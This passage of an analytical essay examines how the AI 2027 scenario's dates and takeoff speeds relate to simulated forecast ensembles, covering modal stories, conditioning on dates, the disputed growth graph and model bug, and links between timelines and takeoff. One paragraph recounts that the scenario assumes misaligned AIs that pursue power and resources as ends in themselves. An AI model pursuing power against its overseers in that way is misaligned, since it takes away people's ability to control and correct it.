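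The toy ensemble supports the objection, but it can't show how large the error is in AI 2027. The scenario took its year from Kokotajlo's median when writing began and used the takeoff forecast to help space out the later milestones, rather than adding up calculated modes. Stepwise choice probably had more influence on the events between those dates.

### Surprises that never come

Stepwise choice makes delays too short, but it can also keep rare events from ever happening. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave the example of something extraordinary with a 3% chance of happening each month. In any given month it probably won't happen, so a writer who picks the likeliest outcome each month always leaves it out.

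AI 2027 appeared in April 2025, and its timeline to December 2027 covers 33 months. If an event has a 3% chance of occurring each month, and the months are independent, the chance that it never occurs in that period is 0.97³³, or about 37%. The chance that it occurs at least once is therefore about 63%, yet the stepwise modal story leaves it out. Lifland thought AI 2027 probably had too few surprises for this reason, but added that including more gives critics more improbable events to attack.

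A commenter under *Checking in on AI-2027* gave a simpler example, an image in which each pixel is independently black with 51% probability and white with 49% probability. The most likely single image is completely black, yet almost every image generated this way is about 49% white.

With 1,000 pixels, the all-black image is about 300 million times as likely as any particular image with 490 white pixels. But around 10²⁹⁹ images have 490 white pixels, and only one is all black. About 95% of the images have between 459 and 521 white pixels. The commenter noted that correlations between neighbouring pixels don't remove the problem, and neither do correlations between successive events in a story.

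A story that follows the most likely outcome at each step can leave out a milestone entirely if the steps are short enough. In the toy ensemble, the chance that the coding milestone arrives in the next month, given that it hasn't arrived yet, never rises above about 2%. A writer who decides month by month whether it arrives will therefore always choose no, and the story will never reach it, even though the same ensemble gives an arrival time of 2.1 years when the writer asks when it will arrive.

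A story that leaves out breakthroughs reaches its milestones too late, while one that leaves out wars and new laws usually reaches them too early. Choosing another run may not restore these events, because the whole ensemble can lack them. The SC forecast in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) assumes no large-scale catastrophes, no slowdown by governments or companies and no significant disruption to supply chains. A writer who wants a war to interrupt the supply of chips has to add it from outside the model.

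### How finely to divide the possibilities

When the possibilities aren't numbers, the mode depends on how the writer groups them. Lifland used the goals of a future AI as an example in the discussion under *Checking in on AI-2027*. A writer who lists every possible goal separately may find that "well aligned with human wishes" is more likely than any specific misaligned goal, even if misalignment is more likely overall.

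Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of being well aligned, and the other 70% is spread over many misaligned goals, the most likely of which has a 15% chance. A writer who compares all the goals at once picks the aligned AI, because 30% is more than 15%. A writer who first asks whether the AI is aligned picks misalignment, because 70% is more than 30%, and then picks the misaligned goal with a 15% chance. The two writers end up with opposite stories even though both chose the most likely option at every step.

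AI 2027 decided on misalignment first. It then had the AIs treat things that are useful for almost any goal, such as power and resources, as ends in themselves. In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalled giving that particular outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

They made a similar choice about new algorithms. Lifland explained that if they had gone through a long list of possible improvements month by month, they might have included none, or included them only late in the story. Instead, they assumed that some would arrive before the SC and picked those they considered most likely, even though each might have had less than a 50% chance of arriving so soon. So, shortly before the SC, the story's AIs gain a shared memory bank and "neuralese", a way of reasoning in internal numbers instead of written words.

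The most likely date can also depend on how outcomes are grouped. In the toy ensemble with a 20% chance of a permanent wall, the coding milestone has at most about a 13% chance of falling in any single year. If "never" counts as one outcome alongside the individual years, it is the most likely outcome, even though 80% of runs reach the milestone.

### Choosing the total before the details

The commenter who gave the pixel example borrowed a method from physics. Knowing the most likely exact arrangement of particles in a box is of little use, so physicists work with quantities that summarise the whole box, such as temperature. A scenario writer can similarly choose a summary quantity that matters, find its mode and then draw the details at random from the histories that match. The commenter suggested using the number of breakthroughs by a given date. For the image, the writer would set the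 number of white pixels at 490 and place them at random, which gives a picture like most of the others.

This also works for Lifland's 3% event. Over 33 months, the probability of no such event is 36.6%, of exactly one 37.4%, and of two or more 26%. The modal number is one, so the writer includes one event and draws its month at random. But shortening the period by one month changes the modal number to zero, by 37.7% to 37.3%. When the two most likely numbers are this close, drawing the number at random as well makes more sense than treating the modal number as the forecast.

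The remedy is less helpful for dates. A writer using the toy model who cares most about superintelligence would set its date at the mode, a little under three years, and draw a run that reaches it then. But setting the coding milestone and the takeoff length to their own modes would give 2.1 years plus 4.4 months, or about 2.5 years, so the writer can't match all three modes at once. The modal date also still depends on the units, and on a logarithmic scale it is close to the median of 5.3 years.

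Fixing the modal date of superintelligence, like fixing the median date, leaves the takeoff length largely to chance. A writer who keeps drawing runs until one looks right is choosing by their own judgment.

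## Runs selected because they reach a milestone on a given date

A writer who already has a date in mind can search the ensemble for histories that fit it:

1. Simulate the full ensemble, drawing every parameter from its usual range.
2. Keep the runs that reach the milestone within a window around the chosen date.
3. Pick one of the survivors.

The selected runs are conditioned on reaching the milestone on the given date. Each one follows the model's equations, but that doesn't make the date any more likely, because you could select runs for almost any date in the same way.

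Suppose a story needs the toy coding milestone to arrive at year 2, half the median time. Out of 10,000 runs, about 1,700 reach it within a year-long window centred on that date, about 140 within a month-long window and about five within a one-day window. The year-long window includes runs that are up to six months off, but a narrower one may leave too few runs to show what they have in common. If two-thirds of such runs share some feature, an estimate of that share is typically off by about four percentage points with 140 runs and about 21 with five.

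Reaching a milestone *by* a date is also a different condition from reaching it *on* that date. About 19% of toy runs reach the milestone by year 2, but half of those reach it before year 1.4, so a run picked from that group would usually be too early.

Real ensembles can be smaller. In his May 2025 update to Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, Lifland used 5,000 simulations to estimate how far each change to the model moved his own median. With Lifland's original parameters, about 55% of the time-horizon runs reached the superhuman coder (SC) by the end of 2027. This averages 1.7% of runs per month from April 2025, so a one-month window would contain about 80 of 5,000 runs. Each further condition leaves fewer runs, and the simplest remedy is to simulate more.

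For the last step, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* describes two ways to find a central run among those that remain. (Titotal is the pseudonym of the computational physicist who reviewed the AI 2027 code.) One method calculates the remaining runs' median time horizon in each month and picks the run that stays closest to that curve. The other adds up each run's distance from every other remaining run and picks the run with the smallest total. Both use the logarithm of the time horizon, so a doubling counts equally at any level. Both return a run the model produced, but neither shows how much the other remaining runs differ from it.

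### What an early date selects for

The toy model draws T1 directly, but in a real model the date depends on several hidden parameters. Suppose T1 equals the number of doublings still needed times the length of each doubling. Medians of 16 doublings and 3 months give the toy median of 4 years. If the two parameters are independent and have log standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.69, T1 has a log standard deviation of 0.8, as in the toy model.

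Keeping only the runs that arrive at year 2 shifts the logarithm of each parameter, on average, in proportion to that logarithm's variance. The doubling time accounts for three-quarters of the total variance, so its median falls from 3 months to 1.8, while the median number of doublings falls only from 16 to 13.5. The doubling time changes more only because the modeller was less sure of it.

The selected runs still vary widely. The middle 80% range from about 9 doublings of 2.8 months each to about 21 doublings of 1.1 months each. In 31% of the selected runs, the milestone takes more than 16 doublings, so it is harder to reach than in the median run but still arrives early.

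The filter also creates a correlation between the number of doublings and their length, which are independent in the full ensemble. In the selected runs, the two must multiply to 24 months, so runs that need more doublings always have shorter ones. A writer who studied only these runs might wrongly conclude that harder milestones make AI progress faster.

### How the horizon becomes infinite

In the AI 2027 time-horizon model, the date also depends on the shape of the growth curve. The forecasters call the accelerating runs superexponential. If the first doubling takes T₀ and each one is shorter than the last by a fraction α, the time for n doublings is:

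t = T₀ + T₀(1 − α) + … + T₀(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ = T₀ × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

Solving for n and doubling the starting horizon H₀ that many times gives the horizon at time t:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With the model's 15-minute start, 4.5-month first doubling and 10% reduction, this becomes:

H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58), with t in months

The bracketed term reaches zero at the 45-month limit, where the horizon becomes infinite. The table leaves out any speed-up from AI doing research, which would make all these horizons arrive earlier.

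| Months from the start | Steady growth | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 44 | 220 hours | 9 million working years |

The threshold for the SC hardly matters close to the limit. Raising it from Lifland's median of ten working years to his 90th percentile of 1,200 working years delays the SC by about four months on the accelerating curve and about 31 months on the steady curve.

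Titotal objected that the limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon either. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would also reach an infinite horizon in 45 months. The AI Futures Project replied that a less capable AI should start further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer. Under that rule, an AI with a one-millisecond horizon would have a first doubling time of about three years and would reach an infinite horizon in about 30 years. This is a reasonable repair, but it means a modeller can't change the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time.

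The case for an infinite horizon depends on METR's definition of task length as the time a human would take. Under that definition, an AI has an infinite 80% horizon if it succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of any length that humans can do. If AI can reach that level with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must eventually grow faster than any steady doubling. The AI Futures Project also argues that long tasks require the same few skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that improves at those skills can advance quickly on all long tasks.

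Titotal found the original justification weak, partly because AI has far more examples of short tasks than long ones to learn from. The AI Futures Project conceded that its reasoning was underdeveloped at publication, but now thinks it should have given accelerating growth more than a 45% chance.

Neither of its arguments is specific to a 10% reduction. Lifland estimated the difficulty of different doublings without checking what reduction his answers implied. They corresponded to about 7% per doubling between hours and weeks, and 30% between weeks and years. By his own intuition, the constant 10% is too aggressive for short tasks compared with long ones.

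Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that the accelerating phase has already begun for software tasks whose results an AI can easily check, because the AI can keep finding and fixing its mistakes for as long as the task takes. This is a judgment about 50% horizons on unusually favourable tasks, so it is only weak evidence about the 80% horizon needed for the SC.

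### Different routes to March 2027

In AI 2027, the SC arrives in March 2027. Runs can reach it that month in very different ways. For each growth shape, the table gives the first doubling time that produces a March 2027 arrival when Lifland's other original parameters are at their medians. The last column gives an estimate of how common each shape is among the runs that arrive that month, if only the shape and the doubling time vary.

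| Growth shape | Share of all runs | First doubling time | Share of March 2027 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating (each doubling 10% shorter) | 45% | 5.2 months | 67% |
| Steady | 45% | 2.6 months | 33% |
| Slowing (each doubling 10% longer) | 10% | 1.1 months | under 1% |

An accelerating run can reach the milestone on the given date with an ordinary doubling time. A steady run needs either a doubling time so short that only about one draw in nine is shorter, or an ordinary doubling time and an SC that requires a horizon of only about three working weeks. Fewer than one draw in ten gives a threshold that low.

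A stronger speed-up from AI isn't enough by itself for a steady run to reach the SC milestone by March 2027. If research at that milestone goes 40 times as fast, which is Lifland's 90th percentile, the steady run reaches it in about June 2027, compared with September 2028 at the median speed-up. Steady runs that reach the SC by March therefore tend to combine several moderately favourable draws.

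These figures use the code published with AI 2027, which contained a bug. Halfway to the SC, the program had AI speeding up research by 3.06x instead of the 1.87x Lifland intended. Correcting this alone delays the median date by about nine months.

If a writer still insists on March 2027, the corrected model's runs must grow faster to reach the milestone by then. In the same calculation, the first doubling time falls from 5.2 to 4.1 months for the accelerating run and from 2.6 to 2.0 months for the steady run. The accelerating share rises to about 80%. Because the filter fixes the date, the bug's effect appears in the hidden parameters instead, where readers are less likely to notice it.

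### The disputed graph

AI 2027 included a graph of METR's measurements of past models, with a curve that reached the superhuman coder (SC) milestone in March 2027. According to the caption, each doubling was 15% easier than the last. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, wrote soon after publication that the time horizons of OpenAI's newest models fell on the faster curve the team had predicted. Kokotajlo also shared a graph and wrote that the new data seemed consistent with the prediction, but that it was far too early to call.

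In June 2025, titotal reported that no version of the model had produced the curve. The model made each doubling 10% shorter than the last, not 15%. It also forecast only 80% horizons, but one of the shared graphs showed 50% horizons. The curve didn't match the 15% figure either, since its horizon took about a year and a half to go from 8 to 16 seconds but only about a year to go from 16 to 30. Lifland confirmed that the curve was separate from the model and was meant to give only a rough sense of it.

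Lifland then plotted simulated runs that reached the SC in March 2027 alongside the curve. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the curve did not closely represent those runs, and apologised.

The AI Futures Project later found that the curve also did not correctly show the 15% easier doublings described in its caption. The code had applied the reduction to doublings of the horizon's logarithm instead of doublings of the horizon. With horizons in seconds, doubling the logarithm turns 10 seconds into 100, and 100 into 10,000. Only a few such steps separate a horizon of seconds from one of years, so the curve had the wrong shape.

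The published curve was at the edge of the range of the simulated runs. It rose faster in 2025 but reached a similar level by the start of 2027. A correct 15% curve would have been well within the range, although it also rose faster than the central run in the near term.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain because two descriptions of the central run conflict. The main text uses runs that reach the SC in March 2027, but a footnote uses runs that reach it in the ensemble's median month, which was August 2027 for Lifland's original parameters.

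The AI Futures Project argued that the mistake had made its case look weaker than it was. The central run had lower horizons in 2025 than the published curve, so against that run the new results would have looked like stronger evidence for an early SC. This argument is fair about the speed of progress, but it doesn't show that growth was accelerating, since steady and accelerating curves with the same first doubling time are almost identical for the first year. The project acknowledged that the results were mostly evidence about the doubling time.

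The AI Futures Project rejected most of titotal's wider critique. Titotal argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model that lacks strong conceptual support or validation against data. It replied that people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that an imperfect model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

It still paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for the problems they had found. The resulting fixes and improvements, along with a few changes it made on its own, moved the median SC date in Lifland's time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of an SC by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. A run that reached SC in March 2027 was still possible, but it was now much further from the middle of the ensemble.

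### Forcing the date

The 15% reduction is an example of forcing a date rather than conditioning on it. The AI Futures Project chose 15% so that a simple curve would reach the SC at roughly the right time without a simulation of AI speeding up research. This one parameter therefore had to represent the effects of several. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, raising the reduction from 10% to 15% shortens the time to a ten-year horizon from 37 months to 28.

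In the toy ensemble, a writer who wants to halve the four years to the coding milestone can force either parameter:

| Method | Doublings needed | Doubling time | Growth in the first six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced doubling time | 16 | 1.5 months | 16x |
| Forced number of doublings | 8 | 3 months | 4x |
| Conditioned on year 2 (medians) | 13.5 | 1.8 months | 10x |

All three histories reach the milestone at year 2, but they differ noticeably within months. They also differ in plausibility. About 16% of draws give a doubling time of 1.5 months or less, but only 4% give 8 doublings or fewer. The writer may not notice that the second assumption is more extreme, because both produce the chosen date.

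Forcing can show what would have to change for a milestone to arrive early. A modeller can also turn it into conditioning by drawing all but one parameter at random and solving for the value of the last one that gives the chosen date. Each resulting run needs a weight, which is higher if that value was likely in the first place and lower if a small change in the value would move the date a long way. The shares in the March 2027 table come from this method.

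### Checking the run against the past

Runs selected only because they reach a milestone on a future date may not fit the past. A modeller can check this by backcasting, which means running the growth curve backwards from the starting date and comparing it with earlier measurements.

Backcasting distinguishes the two main routes to March 2027. Two years before the start, ignoring any speed-up from AI, the accelerating run with a 5.2-month first doubling has a horizon of about 73 seconds, while the steady run with a 2.6-month doubling time has a horizon of 1.5 seconds. METR's long-term trend, in which the horizon doubled about every seven months, gives about 84 seconds.

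This is evidence against the steady run but doesn't rule it out, because growth might have sped up shortly before the simulation began. METR found a doubling time of about four months from 2024 onwards. The AI Futures Project also warns against relying too heavily on backcasts, because the measurements are few and noisy and are combined from three sets of tasks.

Running the model backwards and comparing it with past data could have caught the bug in the AI speed-up before publication. When titotal ran the published code backwards, the speed-up fell below 1x, which would mean AI had slowed research in earlier years. The accelerating curve also fitted past horizons poorly. With the bug fixed, it fitted much better, and the steady curve missed the earliest measurements by more. The AI Futures Project admitted that it hadn't run this test before publication and that the good fit was partly luck.

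Curves that fit past data about equally well can give very different forecasts. Titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's data and found a negligible difference in fit. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months.

Measurements made after the simulation starts provide a further test, but the result can depend on the starting date. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. The 15-minute starting value came from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February. The doubling time between the two releases is about seven months. The simulations start on 1 April, and counting from that date gives about 5.3 months. The AI Futures Project calculated about four months because it counted 3.2 months between 1 April and GPT-5's release instead of 4.2.

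If we count from April and again ignore AI speed-ups, the accelerating run gives a horizon of 26 minutes at GPT-5's release, and the steady run gives 46. If we count from February, they give about 31 and 65 minutes. Both of these are too high, but the accelerating run is still much closer.

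## How takeoff speed depends on the chosen date

Choosing a date for the coding milestone also changes which takeoff lengths are likely. In the main models, runs with an early milestone tend to have a short takeoff, so a takeoff length taken from all the runs is usually too long for a story with an early milestone and too short for one with a late milestone.

In the toy ensemble, fixing T1 also fixes Z1, at ln(T1/4) / 0.8. Putting that into the formula for takeoff length gives:

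ln T2 = 0.75 × ln(T1/4) + 0.8 × Z2

Z2 is below zero in half of the draws, so the median takeoff length for a given date is (T1/4)^0.75 years.

| Coding milestone | Median takeoff | Middle 80% of takeoffs | Takeoffs under a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 7 months | 2.6 to 20 months | 74% |
| Year 4 | 12 months | 4.3 to 33 months | 50% |
| Year 8 | 20 months | 7 to 56 months | 26% |
| Any date | 12 months | 3.3 to 43 months | 50% |

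If a writer moves the milestone from year 4 to year 2 but keeps the 12-month takeoff, that takeoff is slower than in 74% of the runs that reach the milestone in year 2. The ranges of takeoff length for the two dates still overlap a lot, so an early date makes a slow takeoff less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Why early tends to mean fast

Lifland gave the main argument in the AXRP interview. Forecasters don't know how much capability AI gains from each unit of input, such as computing power or research, and this uncertainty affects the time both before and after the coding milestone. If AI automates coding within a year, it must have needed relatively little extra training compute and algorithmic progress to get there, so it probably needs relatively little more to reach superintelligence.

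If the capability gained from each unit of input were the only uncertain quantity, T1 and the takeoff time would be proportional, and doubling that quantity would halve both. In the toy ensemble, halving T1 shortens the median takeoff by only 41%, and individual runs vary widely around that median.

The argument is weaker if coding arrives early for reasons specific to coding. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) expected AI to automate coding and running experiments before it could choose experiments well, partly because there is plenty of code to learn from and code is easier to check. An AI might therefore master coding early while its research taste is still poor and has far to improve. They also pointed out that if coding is the last skill to arrive, the first superhuman coder (SC) may already be a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). A late SC milestone would then lead to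 a fast takeoff.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) found a strong relationship between date and takeoff speed, in the same direction as Lifland's. Davidson defines takeoff as the period from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks, so it ends at human-level AI instead of superintelligence. His best guess was that going from 20% to full automation requires a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute, though he considered anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible.

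If human-level AI is easier to develop, this gap is probably smaller. It can't be larger than the distance from today's AI to human-level AI, so if human-level AI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training run, the gap must be less than 1,000-fold.

Companies can also cross the gap faster while the largest training run uses only a small share of the world's AI chips, because they can scale up quickly by taking a larger share. Davidson estimated that, without help from AI, effective compute would initially grow about fivefold per year, then about 2.5-fold once the share could no longer rise. Crossing a 100-fold gap takes about 2.9 years at the faster rate and about 5 at the slower one.

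Davidson's Monte Carlo simulation excluded combinations of a low training requirement and a large gap. This lowered the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold and shortened takeoff from about five years, with best-guess inputs, to about four. Assuming that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy shortened takeoff further, to about three years.

The model's online results, *Monte Carlo analysis*, list percentiles separately for each date and each takeoff length. The median dates for 20% and full automation, 2038 and 2043, are five years apart, but the median takeoff is 2.9 years, partly because the takeoff figure leaves out runs that don't reach full automation by 2100. A writer can't get the typical takeoff for an early date from these percentiles and needs the individual runs, which Davidson plotted by date and takeoff length.

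New evidence can also change both the date and the takeoff speed. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* raised the annual growth of effective compute in Davidson's model from about 2.5-fold to 12-fold and cut the training requirement by a factor of 10,000. These changes brought full automation forward to around 2030. They should also shorten takeoff, because crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes 3.7 years at a constant 12-fold rate, compared with 10 years at the old rate, and the lower requirement makes such a large gap less likely.

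The AI Futures Project reported a similar correlation in its December 2025 model. In 17% of all of Lifland's runs, better research taste alone would make progress accelerate at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model. Among the runs that reached the SC in 2027, the share was 35%. By Bayes' rule, the sharply accelerating runs were about 2.6 times as likely as the others to reach the SC in 2027.

Some of the model's parameters strengthen the effects of automation both before and after the SC. The modellers also assumed that coding ability and research taste tend to improve quickly in the same runs, which accounts for part of the correlation. The 35% figure refers only to how sharply research would accelerate, which is just one influence on takeoff length. Even among the runs with an SC in 2027, nearly two-thirds had weaker acceleration than the AI 2027 model.

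### Spare computing power

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claimed the opposite in February 2023. In a passage quoted in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that shorter timelines were more likely to lead to a slower takeoff because there would be "less of a compute overhang", meaning less computing power already in place before anyone knows how to build advanced AI with it. Once someone finds the right algorithm, a company can immediately run it on far more chips than it needs, so capability jumps. The jump is smaller if the algorithm arrives early, because fewer chips have accumulated.

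If the correlation were −0.6 instead of 0.6, the toy ensemble would give a median takeoff of 20 months for a milestone in year 2 and 7 months for one in year 8. The sign of the correlation therefore determines whether a story with an early milestone typically has a slower or faster takeoff than one with a late milestone.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also argued that the overhang is plausibly smaller now than it will be later. New computing technology, a sudden influx of capital, or a moratorium on large training runs could increase it. During a moratorium, companies would not use new chips to train larger models. The overhang also grows with chip production, and *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* contrasted Altman's argument with his later plans to expand chip production.

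A commenter on Altman's passage objected that if human-level AI came very soon, companies would not yet be near the limit of how much compute they could use, so the overhang would be large. This objection, which resembles Davidson's point about the share of chips, concerns how many chips a developer could still add, whereas Altman was concerned with how many exist.

The discussion also distinguished two ways human-level AI could be ten years away. Researchers might keep working and need ten years, or they might stop for ten years and then succeed almost immediately. In the first case, the long wait is evidence that the problem is hard. In the second, the wait is not evidence about difficulty, but chips accumulate during the pause.

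This distinction resolves much of the dispute, because Altman's claim concerns what happens if people hurry or wait, whereas Lifland's concerns what the date reveals about the problem. Both can be right. Suppose that a four-year pause in research leaves the problem just as hard, and that the chips built during the pause halve the length of takeoff:

| | No pause | Four-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | Milestone in year 2, takeoff of 7 months | Milestone in year 6, takeoff of 3.5 months |
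| Hard problem | Milestone in year 8, takeoff of 20 months | Milestone in year 12, takeoff of 10 months |

Delaying the milestone speeds up takeoff for either problem, but the problem with the earlier milestone has the faster takeoff with or without a pause. A writer choosing among runs without a pause should therefore follow Lifland's argument, while one who adds a treaty that halts research for four years should consider making the eventual takeoff faster.

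Even without a pause, Kokotajlo is unsure whether later dates mean slower takeoff. Commenting on the December 2025 model, he wrote that part of him expected an extremely fast takeoff on longer timelines, because vast computing power would have accumulated by then. He also thought that the first methods to reach the milestones would use compute inefficiently, leaving AI researchers large efficiency gains to find. He wanted to think about this further and did not estimate the size of the effect.

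There is little evidence on how much AI research would speed up with more compute. In an informal poll that Kokotajlo and Lifland cited, six AI safety researchers gave a median estimate that ten times as much compute would make their research go 1.18 times as fast. A Twitter poll with 185 responses gave a median between 1.2 and 2 times. But those answers concern human researchers, and compute may matter more when AI has made research labour abundant and experiments are the main constraint.

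### What the AI 2027 takeoff forecast assumed

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast started from a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027, the date in the story, and assumed no growth in training compute after that. Its milestones included the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), which is vastly better than the best human researcher. The gap between the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and the SIAR is twice the gap between an automated version of an AI company's median researcher and the SAR.

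| Milestone | Median date | 80% range | Date in the story | Speed-up of research | Years to next milestone without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | March 2027 (assumed) | – | March 2027 | 5x | 4, or 0 in 15% of runs |
| SAR | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | August 2027 | 25x | 19 |
| SIAR | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | November 2027 | 250x | 95 |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | June 2027 to after 2100 | December 2027 | 2,000x | – |

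The last column gives the median time that human researchers would need with a fixed supply of hardware. The simulation turned this into calendar time by letting the speed-up rise exponentially from one milestone to the next. If a stage needs H years of human research, and the speed-up grows by a constant percentage with each of those years from A to B, it takes:

H × (1/A − 1/B) / ln(B/A)

For the stage from SAR to SIAR, this gives 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or about 0.3 years. The same calculation gives 0.16 years from SIAR to superintelligence. Both match the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland published.

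Their three stage medians (0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years) add up to about nine months, which would put superintelligence in December 2027, as in the story. The median of the simulated totals is 13 months, because each stage's distribution has a long right tail. The December 2027 match may be a coincidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained that their forecasts sometimes differ from the story because they kept adjusting the forecasts after fixing the story's sequence of events. They considered the story's dates nearly as plausible as their medians.

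The evidence for the speed-ups is thin. For the SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how much it would help in each of several ways and multiplied the estimates, which gave 417x. They thought this was too high and settled on 25x, because two methods that relied on small surveys gave 26x and 24x. In one survey, eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best people rather than its median ones. Their median answer was 6.25 times.

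Forecasters at FutureSearch expected a slower takeoff than the main forecast. Their medians were 0.55 years from SC to SAR and, if the SAR arrived in 2027, one year from SAR to SIAR. The main forecast gave 0.3 years for each.

The March 2027 start affects the forecast's assumptions about computing power and barriers to progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland projected that the leading company would have computing power equivalent to about 10 million Nvidia H100 chips that year, and they estimated how many AI researchers could run on 5% of it. They also reasoned that most barriers to an SAR in 2027 would prevent an SC as well, so if an SC does arrive that year, those barriers are probably absent. This reasoning is similar to Lifland's later argument about correlation, and it applies only because the SC comes early.

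The date also determines how much research has already taken place. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a stock S of ten years of research, at the 2025 pace, by the time AI could replace a median researcher at the company, shortly before the SC. If humans would then need x more years to reach the SAR, the human-only time from SAR to SIAR is:

(S + x) × [((S + x)/S)² − 1]

With S = 10 and x = 5, this gives 19 years. If the SC came so late that S had doubled to 20, the next stage would need only 14 years of human research if x stayed at 5, but about 38 if x doubled as well. Under this formula, a late takeoff can therefore be faster or slower, depending on whether the remaining distance grows with the distance already covered. Lifland's argument is a reason to expect that it grows.

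### Joining two forecasts

A spliced run uses one model for the history before a milestone and another for the history after it. Lifland and Jurkovic's timelines forecast ended at the superhuman coder (SC) milestone, where the takeoff forecast began. The code for both forecasts, uvafan's *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations*, has a separate simulation and parameter file for each.

A splice in March 2027 keeps the dates consistent, because the takeoff forecast was made for that month. Attaching the same takeoff to another date, such as the median of the timelines forecast, is an error. In the toy ensemble, the median takeoff is 7 months for runs that reach the milestone in year 2, but only about one in ten runs that reach it in year 8 have a takeoff that short.

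Drawing the two parts at random from separate ensembles causes a different error. In the toy ensemble, the coding milestone arrives within two years and takeoff lasts less than six months in about 11% of runs. If the program draws T1 and T2 independently, the figure falls to about 5%. Histories with a milestone after year 8 and a takeoff of more than two years become rarer by the same amount. Splicing therefore understates the probability of both extremes, even when each forecast is accurate on its own.

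In AI 2027, the split could lose any correlation that depends on how the SC came about. The takeoff simulation did not take into account whether research had produced unusually large gains per unit of input before the SC, or whether the first simulated half had reached the SC with a large supply of chips or with efficient algorithms. Within the takeoff, the forecast did correlate the human-only time from SC to SAR with the time from median researcher to SAR, using a coefficient of 0.8, so a slow first stage usually led to a slow second one.

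In the unified model of December 2025, each run keeps the same parameters throughout, so filtering runs by the date of the coding milestone also changes the distribution of takeoff speeds. With Lifland's parameters, the median takeoff from SC to superintelligence is longer than in the AI 2027 forecast, but 38% of runs are at least as fast as that forecast's median. Very fast and very slow takeoffs are both less common than in the earlier forecast. The AI Futures Project attributes this mainly to growth in computing power, which the earlier forecast left out.

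A single model can still get the correlation between date and takeoff speed wrong. Kokotajlo trusts the new model less on takeoff speeds than on timelines, and his doubts about accumulated compute apply to the model's equations as well as its parameter values.

### Compute, money and staff

The date of the coding milestone is also linked to the other numbers in a story. In the AXRP interview, Lifland said the AI 2027 team could adjust the compute figures fairly easily after writing the scenario, but that moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029, or doubling or halving its speed, would have taken a lot of work. A writer who moves the date may be tempted to leave the other numbers unchanged.

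Moving the story to a later date can contradict its own definitions if only some of its numbers are updated. For an AI to count as an SC in AI 2027, the company must be able to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated that 5% of the 2027 supply could run about 50,000 such agents at the SAR stage. At 30 agents per researcher, that implies a projected research staff of about 1,700. If a writer delays the story by two years and triples the staff to 5,000, but keeps the 2027 chips and the same computing power per agent, the company can run only 10 agents per researcher, and its AI no longer counts as an SC.

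If the writer increases the computing power tenfold and keeps the staff unchanged, an AI that needs ten times as much computing power to run could qualify as an SC. A later SC may therefore be less efficient, which leaves more room for quick efficiency gains after it arrives. This is partly why Kokotajlo is unsure whether a later SC means a faster or slower takeoff.

The chosen date also affects how much money AI companies have to spend. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project cited Epoch AI data that put the revenue of leading AI companies at about $20 billion, growing about 4.1-fold per year. Two more years at that rate would multiply revenue by 17, so companies in a story moved from 2027 to 2029 would need to be much richer. The writer could instead assume that growth slows, which might itself explain the delay, but then the company would have less money for chips during takeoff.

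If effective compute keeps growing 12-fold a year, the rate used to update Davidson's model, a two-year delay gives companies about 144 times as much effective compute at the coding milestone as in the original story. If the milestone is the same, it must have been much harder to reach than in that story, so by Lifland's argument the takeoff should probably be longer too.

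## Hand-picked runs: how AI 2027 and later scenarios got their dates

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote AI 2027 by hand rather than drawing it from an ensemble of simulated runs. They chose its year first, before finishing the timelines and takeoff models they published with the story.

### Where 2027 came from

After publication, Kokotajlo compared memories with Lifland and gave the fullest account of how they chose the date. They first set the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any cognitive work a human can, in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median. He had based it partly on arguments about how much AI would gain from more training on agency, the ability to carry out long tasks with many steps, and partly on a very crude early version of the benchmark-based forecast for the superhuman coder (SC). In the AXRP interview, Lifland recalled that Kokotajlo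 had also argued in 2024 that, if existing trends continued, AI would max out every benchmark he knew of by the end of 2027.

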